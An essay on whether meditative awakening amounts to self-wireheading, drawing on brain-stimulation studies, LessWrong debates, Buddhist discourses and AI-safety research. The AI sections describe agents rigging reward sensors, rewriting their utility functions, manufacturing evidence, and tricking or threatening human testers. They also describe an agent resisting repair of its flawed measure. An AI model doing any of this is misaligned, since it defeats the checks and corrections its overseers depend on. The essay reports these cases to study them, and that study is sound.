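# Whether meditative awakening is a form of self-wireheading

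## The two ideas and how they came to be compared

Wireheading means raising the internal signal an agent uses to judge how well things are going, without making them go any better. The word first referred to stimulating brains with electrodes, and AI researchers now use it for programs that tamper with their own rewards. In Buddhism, awakening is a lasting change that ends or greatly weakens craving and the suffering Buddhists attribute to it. Since 2018, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have argued over whether people who awaken have wireheaded themselves.

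A meditator who stops suffering while his circumstances stay the same may have solved a problem, or he may only have turned off the warning of one. Jeffery Martin, who has interviewed many people who say they have awakened, describes a man whose father and sister both died in the same week. Over dinner the man told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. A colleague of Martin's took the man's girlfriend aside, and she said he was sleeping badly, had no proper appetite and went about with tense muscles. He may have been free of suffering while his body grieved, or his feelings may have stopped tracking his actual condition. Her account fits either reading, though his report of no stress at all counts somewhat against the first.

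### From rats to reward signals

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, reported that rats would work for no reward except a pulse of electric current to the brain. They placed electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, and in several other sites, and gave each rat a lever that switched the current on. At the most effective sites, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats soon stopped pressing. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one short session a day with two levers, one for food and one for current. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to govern hunger, spent their sessions pressing for current and starved.

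Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes into patients' brains and in some cases let them stimulate themselves by pressing a button. In the early 1970s, one young man, whom Heath labelled B-19, pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. The experiment was part of an attempt to change his homosexuality, and few people would defend it now. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals, to treat chronic pain. The current also gave her an erotic feeling. At worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her,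 then demanded it back.

Her begging fits poorly with the usual picture of the wirehead as blissful. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have argued that electrodes like these may drive wanting more than enjoyment, and a rat cannot report which of the two it feels. This matters for a comparison with Buddhism because an animal that cannot leave the lever is full of craving, while a person who awakens is supposed to have very little. If awakening is wireheading, the likeness must lie in something other than compulsion. The obvious candidate is the neglect of food, washing and family, which stopped mattering once the reward signal no longer depended on them.

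From the late 1960s the science fiction writer Larry Niven wrote about addicts who run a current into the pleasure centre of the brain, and "wirehead" caught on as the name for them. AI researchers had met a version of the problem before they borrowed the word. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. He found that one rule had earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, used "wireheading" for a learning program that tampers with the machinery behind its reward signal instead of doing its task. That signal is a number meant to track what the designers want.

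The vocabulary has since been applied to people again. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, count "reward hacking" in games and social networks among the ways of stimulating the human pleasure centre, along with drugs and electricity, and they worry that people might give up all outside activities. The essay *Wireheading Done Right* defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time, and it sets out to make a good case for becoming one. A thoroughly contented monk might meet that broad definition without further argument. To apply the AI sense, someone would also have to show that the monk's reward signal no longer tracks a target.

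### The Buddhist terms

Buddhism starts from *duḥkha*, a Sanskrit word translated as suffering, dissatisfaction or unease. Baker, in *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, traces it to craving (*tṛṣṇā*, or *taṇhā* in Pali, the language of the early texts), a thirst for what seems good for oneself, together with aversion to what seems bad. In the LessWrong dispute, "craving" generally covers both the urge to get or keep what is pleasant and the urge to be rid of what is unpleasant. Cessation is the end of *duḥkha*. In Buddhist tradition, it also includes release from the cycle of rebirth, which the disputants mostly leave out.

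Craving differs from valence, which is the pleasant or unpleasant quality an experience has with or without craving. Baker's example is a blood test. The needle is unpleasant for everyone, but some people watch with interest and others dread it, and on a Buddhist analysis the suffering comes from the dread. Equanimity is feeling the needle without the dread. Baker concludes that, for Buddhists, a person's well-being depends mainly on how they respond to what happens and much less on what they get. Someone who accepts this can object to the premise of the gauge comparison, because if suffering never measured how well a life was going, ending it doesn't disconnect a useful gauge.

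Jhana and awakening are also often confused. A *jhana* is a temporary state of deep absorption in meditation, and the first jhanas are intensely pleasant. Awakening is a lasting trait. *Enlightenment AMA*, an August 2025 LessWrong question-and-answer thread by a meditator who reports several awakenings, says that a jhana takes effort to maintain, while awakening takes no more upkeep than a belief in gravity. He does not claim that awakening eliminates suffering, but estimates that it reduces it by perhaps a factor of ten. When other commenters pressed him on what that number measures, he answered with a comparison to comfortable socks.

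### The dispute since 2018

The argument took off in January 2018 with Valentine's post *Kenshō*, named after the Zen word for a first glimpse of awakening that falls short of full attainment. Valentine, who worked on teaching material for the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs reasoning workshops, wrote that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. He tried to convey it by saying that everything is "fundamentally okay", including death and even the obliteration of humanity, which he also called tragic. This was bound to cause alarm on a forum where many people worry about human extinction. Valentine complained that readers took him to mean either that nothing matters or that an enlightened person feels good whatever happens, and he rejected both readings.

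One early commenter asked for evidence that an outsider could check, such as a run of useful insights on some other subject. Valentine replied that he cut through confusion more easily, had noticed himself hurting people and had mended things with a former partner, was reworking the workshop material, and could go for 36 hours at a stretch when he had to. Most of this rests on his own word, and he predicted that it would sound strange. Claybrough reread the thread some years later and judged, in *Jonathan Claybrough's Shortform*, that Said Achmiz, its most persistent sceptic, had asked for observable benefits and mostly failed to get them.

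The charge of wireheading came from a reader of Martin's paper. He noted that its subjects reported ever greater well-being while those around them often saw no change, and concluded that Martin had found wireheading, not enlightenment. He said he meant the people in the paper and not Valentine. Martin calls the subjects' condition "persistent non-symbolic experience", or PNSE. Slate Star Codex's *The PNSE Paper* (2019) explains the term as a culturally neutral code word for enlightenment, and warns that Martin is not a detached observer, since he is a Reiki practitioner with a research centre devoted to the subject.

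A blunter version came from outside the forum in November 2018. In *Peanut Butter*, Jacob interviewed a friend who goes by deluks917, meditates for half an hour a day and thinks Buddhism is right about suffering and desire. "Authentic Buddhism is basically a guide to wireheading," deluks917 told him. He described a strict follower as a monk who sits all day, eats one bowl of rice and has simply found a way to be very happy. Deluks917 said he would not use a device that put him in that state, and that this was why he was not very interested in nirvana. He worries constantly about AI destroying the world, and although the worry makes him suffer, he thinks his caring probably reduces the total amount of suffering.

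deluks917's position is unusual because he accepts nearly everything that Buddhists claim for awakening and still turns it down. His picture of the monk fits early Buddhism better than the later Mahāyāna tradition. Baker explains that the Mahāyāna ideal is the bodhisattva, who could leave the cycle of rebirth but stays to help others. Jacob objected that a meditator's calm relieves only the meditator, while inventing antibiotics relieves people who never meditate. A commenter on the interview replied by citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who meditates for hours a day and credits the practice with helping him see through ideology. One successful author is weak evidence about meditators in general, but his example shows that long practice doesn't have to lead to idleness.

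Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer with a background in cognitive science, tried to demystify awakening in a March 2018 post and in a series he began in 2020. The series was about the "three characteristics of existence", the Buddhist doctrine that experience is impermanent, unsatisfactory and without a self. In it he argued that craving, rather than awakening, resembles wireheading, because craving makes the mind chase good feelings instead of what those feelings are about.

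Steven Byrnes, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* introduces as a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist, took up the question in *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (2024). The post offers a theory of what changes in the brain's model of itself, but Byrnes declines to say whether the change is good. He grants that most people who go through it are glad they did, but writes that if he brainwashed himself into caring only about paperclips, he would be glad of that afterwards too. He relies heavily on Martin's paper but treats it as a collection of anecdotes because he has heard doubts about its reliability. He estimates that he has meditated for several hours in his life. His January 2026 revision of the post changed a piece of terminology but not the substance.

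The discussion continued in 2025 with *Enlightenment AMA*, which reports that awakening mostly annihilated its author's desire but left him with motivation. He compared this to a doctor who works hard for every cancer patient but no longer suffers when one dies. He also disclosed two psychotic episodes along the way and said they were not worth the damage to his daily life. New posts on meditation were still linking to *Kenshō* in the first half of 2026.

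### Two senses of "wirehead", and four possible answers

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "wirehead" in different senses. A commenter on Sotala's series pointed out that meditators usually use it for somebody who has practised himself into a stupor. Sotala means something that happens to nearly everyone, the pursuit of good feeling over one's actual aims. A busy and ambitious person can be a wirehead in Sotala's sense without coming near a stupor. The two senses also call for different evidence. One can check whether meditators go numb by looking at whether they still hold down jobs and answer their friends' messages, but this shows very little about whether they chase good feelings, which is a question about motives.

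Someone who considers awakening a form of self-wireheading would say that the meditator has made himself feel good without improving his life or the world. Someone who disagrees would say that the meditator still sees his troubles and acts on them, and has lost only the suffering he used to add. Sotala holds the reverse of the first view, that the wireheading lies in ordinary craving and awakening corrects it.

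Whether awakening counts as wireheading may also depend on what the practice changed: a person's senses, how they evaluate what they sense, what they believe, or how strongly an evaluation moves them to act. The man at dinner with Martin would have said "deeply peaceful" if he had stopped taking in that his sister was dead, but he might have said the same if he had taken it in completely and stopped fighting it. After Byrnes's post appeared, a Zen practitioner wrote on LessWrong that some people do wirehead their way to something like awakening, which Zen regards as a failure and certain other Buddhist traditions regard as success.

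## What wireheading means for an agent with a reward signal

An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it, without improving the state of affairs that the signal ought to track. A cleaning robot has not wireheaded if its signal rises because it has cleaned more rooms. Nor has it wireheaded if its counter jams at a high number through wear, because it did nothing to jam the counter.

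Researchers can specify both the reading and the target for a simple artificial agent, whereas in a human even the reading is hard to identify. From 2011 onwards, several researchers wrote down both for artificial agents to work out which ones would tamper with their own readings.

### A rigged sensor

A compact model comes from Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. An agent acts, and its action leaves the world in some state *s*. A utility function *u* gives every state a number for how good that state really is, as judged by whoever set the task. The agent never sees this number. It sees only what comes out of a further component, the self-delusion function *d*:

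*r* = *d*(*u*(*s*))

Here *r* is the observed reward, the agent's reward signal. The function *d* maps one reward to another. It is part of the state *s* because the condition of the agent's sensors is a fact about the world that the agent's actions can change.

As long as the sensor works, *d* is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program modifies its sensor so that it always reports 1, *d* becomes a constant function. The utility function *u* does not change, and a loss still goes in as −1, but it comes out as 1. Wireheading requires a *d* that raises the reading, because an agent that maximizes *r* would gain nothing by jamming its sensor at −1, even though that would break the connection between input and reading just as thoroughly.

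Whether an agent has any reason to rig its sensor depends on what it maximizes. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, picks the action with the highest expected *r*, regardless of the true value *u*(*s*), so it chooses to rig the sensor because that gives it the most reward. A "utility agent" picks the action with the highest expected *u*(*s*), so it gains nothing from rigging the sensor. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents using Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers pleasant delusions for life, which the reinforcement learner would enter and the utility agent would not. However, a utility agent needs someone to write *u* down, which is manageable for chess and very hard for a goal like making people happy.

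The idea behind *d* goes back to the "delusion box" in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment and runs any program the agent gives it, so it can rewrite the agent's entire observation as well as the reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard calls it a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rat, whose lever also acted directly on the reward.

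Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use the box. They argued that a reward maximizer would set it to output the maximum reward forever. If such an agent averages 0.5 out of a possible 1 without the box, their inequality implies that it would use the box by the time it believes the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist. An agent with a goal defined over its observations would also use the box, to produce observations that satisfy the goal. So would an agent that scores points for predicting its next observation, since it could feed itself a predictable stream. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, because it would learn little from a program it wrote itself. These arguments concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems.

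Ring and Orseau's comparison with drug use also bears on meditation. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to blind themselves to the world, which Ring and Orseau thought was closer to what happens to people. The reward maximizer has to falsify only its reward, so it can still reason and receive accurate information about everything else. A wireheaded agent can therefore be alert, and a meditator who is clear-headed and well informed could still have a falsified reward signal.

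*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a small demonstration of wireheading. An agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it rewrite its own perceptions. The agent plans six steps ahead, and as soon as the rewriting tile comes within that range, it abandons the search and goes straight to it. After that, every action yields the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

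### Agents that can rewrite their own measure

The delusion function leaves the agent's own standards alone. A program that can edit its own code has another option, which is to change the function that does the scoring. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program with a bug in its text interface. Besides moves, the interface accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that returns 1 for everything. They define three kinds of agent, which treat such a command differently:

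- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present function, but it predicts its own conduct as though no modification could change that conduct.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present function, and it correctly predicts how it will behave after each modification.

Let *u*ₜ be the agent's utility function at step *t*, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*u*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*u*ₜ₊₃ + …, applying each new function to the history up to that point. The ignorant and realistic agents apply *u*ₜ at every step. These two agents use different probabilities, because only the realistic agent predicts the future from how it will actually behave.

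The paper proves that rewriting is always optimal for the hedonistic agent. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that installs the constant function gets that total in any environment. The proof's only assumption about the world is that the constant function is available to install.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If its beliefs, its utility function and the policies open to it all respond to events in the world and take no account of past modifications, it assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It may therefore damage its own circuits by accident, because it has no motive to avoid doing so.

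The result is reassuring for the realistic agent, provided again that its beliefs and original utility function ignore the record of modifications and that its first policy is optimal by the realistic standard. Whatever it later turns itself into will choose actions just as good, by the original function, as its first policy would have chosen. It can still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its computations. The guarantee covers only the situations that its own choices lead to. The model also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that it knows what each one does, and the second assumption is demanding for a real machine. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function, which realistic agents maximize. Beyond that, the theorem shows that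 the agent stays safe even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

### The cleaning robot

Suppose a robot looks after ten rooms and has a measure that counts the clean ones. Under plan A, it works all day and eight rooms end up clean. Under plan B, it rewrites its measure to always read ten. Cleaning can then no longer change the reading, so the robot stops working and only two rooms end up clean.

A hedonistic robot scores each plan with the measure it will have under that plan. Plan A keeps the honest count, which gives 8. Plan B installs the new measure, which gives 10, so the robot chooses plan B. A realistic robot applies the honest count to both plans, gets 8 for plan A and 2 for plan B, and chooses plan A. It can predict that its later self would read 10 under plan B, but it doesn't use that reading to score the plan. Extending the example over many days multiplies every figure by the same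 factor, so neither robot's choice changes.

An ignorant robot also uses the honest count. It wrongly predicts that it would keep cleaning as usual after the rewrite, so it scores both plans at 8 and might pick either.

The realistic robot might still choose an easier trick if it could tape a photograph of spotless rooms over its camera. If its measure counts the clean rooms that the camera shows, the photograph earns ten by the *present* measure and beats plan A. Everitt and colleagues concede the equivalent point about chess in a footnote. Their theorem shows that the program won't change its utility function, but doesn't rule out the program altering the chessboard software that feeds it. The robot will resist the photograph only if its measure applies to the rooms themselves, as a utility agent's does.

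An agent that judges every change by its present measure protects that measure whether it is good or bad. Suppose the designers made a mistake and the robot counts a room as clean whenever the light is off. Repairing the measure would lead to fewer rooms that are "clean" by the current one, so a realistic robot would resist the repair. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, and they add that an agent whose utility function should develop as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

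### Four points of change

Suppose the robot's camera updates a stored map of the rooms, its measure counts the clean rooms on the map, and the count drives its motors. Somebody could interfere with the sensor (the camera), the beliefs (the map), the evaluator (the measure), or the link from evaluation to action (the count's control of the motors). A human brain presumably has something like all four, though it probably doesn't separate them so clearly.

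| Point of change | What the robot does | Reading | Rooms really clean | Wireheading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Tapes a photograph over its camera | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Evaluator | Rewrites its measure to read ten always | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Beliefs | Marks every room clean on its map without looking | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Link from evaluation to action | Disconnects the count from its motors | 2 | 2 | No |

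Researchers have not always called the first two wireheading. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues reserved the term for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward it receives, and they classed plan B as hedonistic self-modification. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) groups both as reward tampering, one aimed at the reward function and the other at its input. The broad usage fits the robot better, because the photograph and the rewrite both raise the reading by interfering with what produces it, and both leave eight rooms dirty.

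The input to an evaluator can also lie inside the agent. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three internal "needs" that grew over time, and rewarded them whenever a need fell. Metoyer makes no claim about biological drives. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some of them also had a button that set all the needs to zero. The button changed only the numbers used to calculate the reward, not the reward formula or the agents' view of the maze. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it.

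The agents could earn more reward by reaching the goal than by only pressing the button. The relief available in one attempt is limited, because an agent can't get rid of more need than it started with. Metoyer calculated after the experiments that, in every one of 200 sampled mazes, some route to the goal earned more total reward than any attempt that failed to reach it. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then finish the task. The agents never learned this strategy, and their behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 the agents learned it in only 3 of 20 runs. So a tampered signal can make an agent lose its target even when wireheading would earn less total reward under that signal.

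Beliefs are the least obvious of the four. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess program that must infer what is valuable from its rewards. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. A loss is therefore worth −1/3 on average, so the program ought to stay neutral. But it can also lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Its inference rules treat a reading of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good. It therefore calculates that this plan is worth 1 and adopts it, manufacturing evidence for whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

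They propose forbidding any action after which the readings the agent expects to see differ from those its current beliefs about value would predict. The agent then cannot expect any permitted action to shift those beliefs in a chosen direction. They proved that such an agent has no incentive to wirehead, but the proof covers only an agent that acts once, and it assumes that the agent's two sets of predictions agree whenever its sensors are accurate.

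Changing the link from evaluation to action is different in kind because it leaves the reading unchanged. The disconnected robot may be useless, since it does nothing about the eight dirty rooms, but it still correctly registers that only two are clean. Weakening the link a little could help if the robot had been pursuing a higher count so hard that it kept draining its battery. Similarly, people who still feel pain in full but are less driven by it have not raised any reading. If the pain itself fades, something before that link has changed, and that change could be wireheading.

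### Reward hacking, learning and a change of goal

An agent can score well on a bad measure without touching the measuring equipment. Suppose the robot's designers define a clean room as one with no visible dirt, and the robot sweeps everything under the rugs. The camera and the count are both accurate, but the designers chose the wrong definition of "clean". This is reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) counts a change in the agent's behaviour as reward hacking if it raises the expected total of the observed reward and lowers the expected total of the intended reward.

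In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) treat wireheading as the special case in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. This division is sensible, but it doesn't perfectly fit Opryshko and colleagues' test, because an agent that jams its sensor and changes nothing else has wireheaded without making the intended result worse. Metoyer makes the same distinction in different terms. An agent that repeatedly drops and picks up its key, because each pick-up relieves a need, is "farming" the reward, while one that presses the reset button is wireheading.

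The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. Designers can stop the robot from hiding dirt under the rugs by defining a clean room better, but no definition will stop a reward maximizer from manipulating a reading it controls. Africa and Ting prove this for an agent that can always get the maximum reward of 1 by manipulation and can never expect more than some lower amount from honest work. If honest cleaning earns at most 0.8, the robot loses at least 0.2 with each honest step compared with manipulation, however much weight it gives to the future. They also report a test on language models that graded their own work. The practical implication is to keep the agent from controlling the reading.

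Learning can also raise a reading by changing something inside the agent, but not all learning is wireheading. When an agent learns, the reading goes up because the agent has got better at reaching its target. Everitt and Hutter make the matching point about evidence with the example of a refrigerator. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who looks inside while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes is deluding themselves.

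Opryshko and colleagues turned the realistic agent's principle into a working filter on learning. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the program makes two trial copies of itself and trains one with the experience and the other without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies by its *current* estimate of value, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In one test, the agent had to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile at the bottom gave a bonus of 5 every time the agent pressed it. An ordinary learner pushed the box down to collect the bonus repeatedly. The filtered agent rejected those experiences, but it accepted them all in a version where collecting the bonus didn't interfere with the task.

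Across seven simulated tasks, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But they needed early experience free of hacks, so that the program could learn what the task looked like without them. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the filter rejects seriously harmful experiences if its estimate of the true value starts out accurate, but the proof doesn't cover a filter that starts with a corrupted estimate.

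A change of goal is harder to tell from wireheading. Suppose the owner converts two of the ten rooms into storage and no longer cares whether they are clean. She edits the robot's measure to leave them out, and its score goes from eight out of ten to eight out of eight without any extra cleaning. That is not wireheading, because the measure still matches what she wants. If the robot removes the same two rooms itself because they are the hardest to clean, while the owner still wants them done, that is wireheading. The new line of code could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the robot's evaluator alone would not distinguish them.

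### Whose target?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written many LessWrong posts on AI alignment, argued in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) that no natural category of wireheading exists, only wireheading relative to a goal that somebody has in mind. In his example, an AI receives reward whenever a human tester presses a button to approve of its behaviour, and it tricks the tester into pressing. This seems clearly to be wireheading if the developers want the tester's real approval. If the tester is instead a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want him to press the button and go away, the same behaviour from the same software serves them efficiently.

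Armstrong tried to sharpen the idea in a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*. He says an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel" that was meant to measure the goal and no longer does. His example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. The AI wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who supply the reward, or builds a small pressurized dome around every barometer. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a disaster, but he hesitates to call it wireheading because the AI has changed something as large as what it was supposed to change. He accepts that borderline cases are unavoidable, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet, and no exact size marks where wireheading stops.

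The word "narrow" also separates wireheading from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize it hard enough. A school that drills its pupils for an exam illustrates the law, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading because the school hasn't taken control of the marking. He regards every case of wireheading as a case of Goodhart's law, but not the reverse. One commenter asked why the distinction matters, since the remedy is a better reward function either way. Another answered that different failures may need different remedies. The robot example supports this, since a better definition of cleanliness would do nothing about the photograph on the camera.

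Armstrong's relativism applies only to the choice of target. Once somebody has fixed the target, it is a fact that two rooms are clean and the reading says ten, but the facts about the robot don't determine what the target should be. Gordon Seidoh Worley pressed this point in a comment on the 2019 post, using the example of a heroin addict. From the inside, he wrote, the addict seems to be getting what he wants, and only people who judge his values by some other standard would see him as a wirehead. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts may at other moments prefer not to have the heroin. He said that he had a minor addiction to reading the news, and had done things that he knew he didn't want to do before, during and after doing them. In such a case the standard comes from the person himself. A contented meditator who regrets nothing gives no sign of wanting otherwise. Nobody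 wrote a specification for human beings either, so anyone who calls him a wirehead has to say which target his reading has stopped tracking.

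## What awakening is said to change, and how it differs from bliss on demand

Whether a meditator's reward signal still tracks its target depends on what awakening changes in the meditator. The most detailed early claims about this are in the Pali discourses, which monks memorized and recited for generations before writing them down. These texts aren't proof that anyone has ever awakened, but they are good evidence of what Buddhists are trying to do, which is partly what the charge of wireheading is about. Buddhists also practise jhana, a state of absorption whose early stages meditators compare to orgasm. The charge would be much easier to support if jhana were the goal of the path.

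### One arrow or two

In *The Arrow*, the Buddha compares an untrained person in pain to a man who is hit by one arrow and then immediately by another. The first arrow is bodily pain, and the second is his distress about it, as he grieves, beats his breast and resists what he feels. He also turns to sensual pleasure, because he knows no other escape. A trained disciple feels the bodily pain without the distress and doesn't seek pleasure to escape the pain.

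The disciple can therefore still feel pain, and *Itivuttaka 44* contains a similar claim about the arahant, a person who has completed the path. Until he dies, his five senses stay intact and he "is sensitive to pleasure & pain", but his passion, aversion and delusion have ended. A note to the translation compares him to a fire that has stopped flaming but still has glowing embers. When he dies, the embers go cold and all experience of body and mind ends.

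Awakening seems to change the link from evaluation to action, one of the four points at which an agent can change. Pain still registers as unpleasant but no longer sets off resistance or flight. The robot with the disconnected motors likewise kept an accurate count of its dirty rooms, and it hadn't wireheaded.

One problem with this answer is that distress is itself unpleasant, so it may be a reading too. Suppose a stubbed toe registers as −3 and distress about it adds −5. An untrained person's total is −8 and the disciple's is −3, although their toes are equally sore. If −3 correctly reflects the injury, the distress made the total too negative, and the disciple's reading is more accurate. But if the distress was also tracking something else, such as the danger of walking on a broken toe, his reading is less negative because it leaves out that information.

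*The Arrow* doesn't settle this, but it does explain that the disciple changed by coming to understand how feelings arise and pass away, and what their attractions and drawbacks are. If that is right, his distress ended because he learned something, which is not wireheading. A sceptic can reply that long training might dull distress even if it teaches nothing.

The man at dinner with Martin is a harder case than a sore toe, because nothing had injured his body when his father and sister died. The disciple in *The Arrow* still feels bodily pain, the first arrow, but not the mental pain of the second. The man's poor sleep and tense muscles could count as the first arrow, but he reported no stress at all. He seems to have lost track of his body as well, which the Buddha does not promise.

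Buddhists and modern meditators disagree about how far the change goes. In the closing verse of *The Arrow*, the wise person feels no mental pleasure or pain, which taken literally would remove joy as well as grief. The Mahāyāna ideal of the bodhisattva leaves more room for being moved by other people's suffering. Among modern meditators, Valentine still found some things tragic, and *Enlightenment AMA* claims only a reduction in suffering. Distress that has shrunk to a tenth still gives some warning, but someone who feels none must get that warning another way.

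### The leper and the fire

In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the wandering ascetic Māgaṇḍiya calls the Buddha "a destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. His objection resembles the complaint that meditators shut down something they need. The Buddha replies that he knows what he gave up. As a young man he had a palace for each of three seasons, and he spent the four months of the rains in one of them with women musicians, without coming down. He says he no longer envies people who live like that.

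He then describes a leper who burns his sores over a pit of embers and gets some enjoyment from it because the sores itch. Once a doctor had cured him, the man would twist away if two strong men dragged him towards the same pit. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that the fire was just as painful before, and that the disease had impaired the leper's faculties so that he mistook the pain for pleasure. The Buddha claims that craving does the same to everyone who chases sensual pleasure.

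In this comparison, awakening changes how a person evaluates things. Craving makes something bad seem good, and awakening corrects this mistake. The cured leper's relief can't prove this, because a leper who had merely lost his taste for fire would also be glad of the change, like Byrnes after his imagined brainwashing. The comparison is persuasive because each burning makes the sores fouler, however much the leper enjoys it. His target is health, so other people can check whether what he enjoys serves it.

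It is less obvious that sensual pleasure has anything like sores. The Buddha argues that the more people indulge, the more they crave, and that nobody has ever heard of a king who lived in luxury, kept his craving and had a mind at peace. One traditional commentator explained that sensual pleasures are painful because they stir up painful states of mind and have painful results later. In *The Lesser Mass of Stress*, the Buddha blames sensuality for burglary, highway robbery and adultery, and for the tortures that kings inflict on the people they catch. But plenty of people enjoy a good meal without committing crimes or wanting a bigger meal the next day. The comparison works well for pleasures that resemble addictions, but other pleasures need a separate argument.

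Later in the conversation, Māgaṇḍiya rubs his limbs and says he is healthy and happy, so he must already have the freedom from disease that the sages praised. The Buddha compares him to a man born blind who proudly wears a greasy rag because someone told him it was a clean white cloth. The Buddha doesn't accept that a person is well just because he feels well, and a critic may hold a contented meditator to the same standard.

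### Using desire to end desire

In Access to Insight's *Brahmana Sutta*, Ananda, a senior disciple of the Buddha, tells a brahman named Unnabha that the aim of the holy life is to abandon desire, and that a monk does this by developing concentration founded first on desire, and then on persistence, intent and discrimination. Unnabha objects that this path would never end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire.

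Ananda asks Unnabha whether he had wanted to come to the park before he set out, and whether that desire went away when he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did. Ananda says that an arahant likewise once wanted to become an arahant, and that this desire went away when he became one.

A robot has wireheaded if it stops cleaning because it has fixed its counter at ten, but not if it stops because all ten rooms are clean. Ananda's example is like the second case, since the desire goes away on arrival, when its goal has been reached. However, the example covers only one desire, and a critic will want to know what motivates an arahant to eat lunch or teach a class.

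Some Buddhists answer that the path ends craving but leaves ordinary willingness alone. The Pali only partly supports this answer. In Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, which prints the Pali of this conversation beside an English translation, the word for desire is *chanda*, a broad term for wanting to do something, rather than *taṇhā*, the usual word for craving. That explains how desire can be useful on the path, but *chanda* is also what Ananda says the path abandons. The discourse therefore doesn't clearly predict the experience of one modern meditator, who reports in *Enlightenment AMA* that desire mostly vanished while motivation stayed.

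### How meditators enter jhana

The people described in the discourses so far still feel pain. Jhana looks much more like pressing Olds and Milner's lever. In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, Chapin explains how he enters the first jhana. He notices a pleasant sensation and narrows his attention to it. Feeling good itself feels good, so the pleasure grows, and attending to the larger pleasure makes it grow again. It becomes an intense, tingling, electric pleasure that people often compare to a prolonged orgasm.

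The meditator then moves through the rest of the sequence by making small shifts of attention. The second jhana is more relaxed, and the third is more relaxed still. Chapin calls the fourth more restful than pleasurable. Four "formless" states follow, in which more and more of ordinary experience drops away. The last is so minimal that he hesitates to call it consciousness.

Other schools have stricter criteria for jhana. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied meditators in the lineage of the Burmese teacher Pa-Auk Sayadaw. These meditators concentrate on the breath until a mental image or inner light appears, and then become absorbed in it. Buddhists have argued for centuries over which states count as jhana, so two people who say they have reached the first jhana may be describing different experiences.

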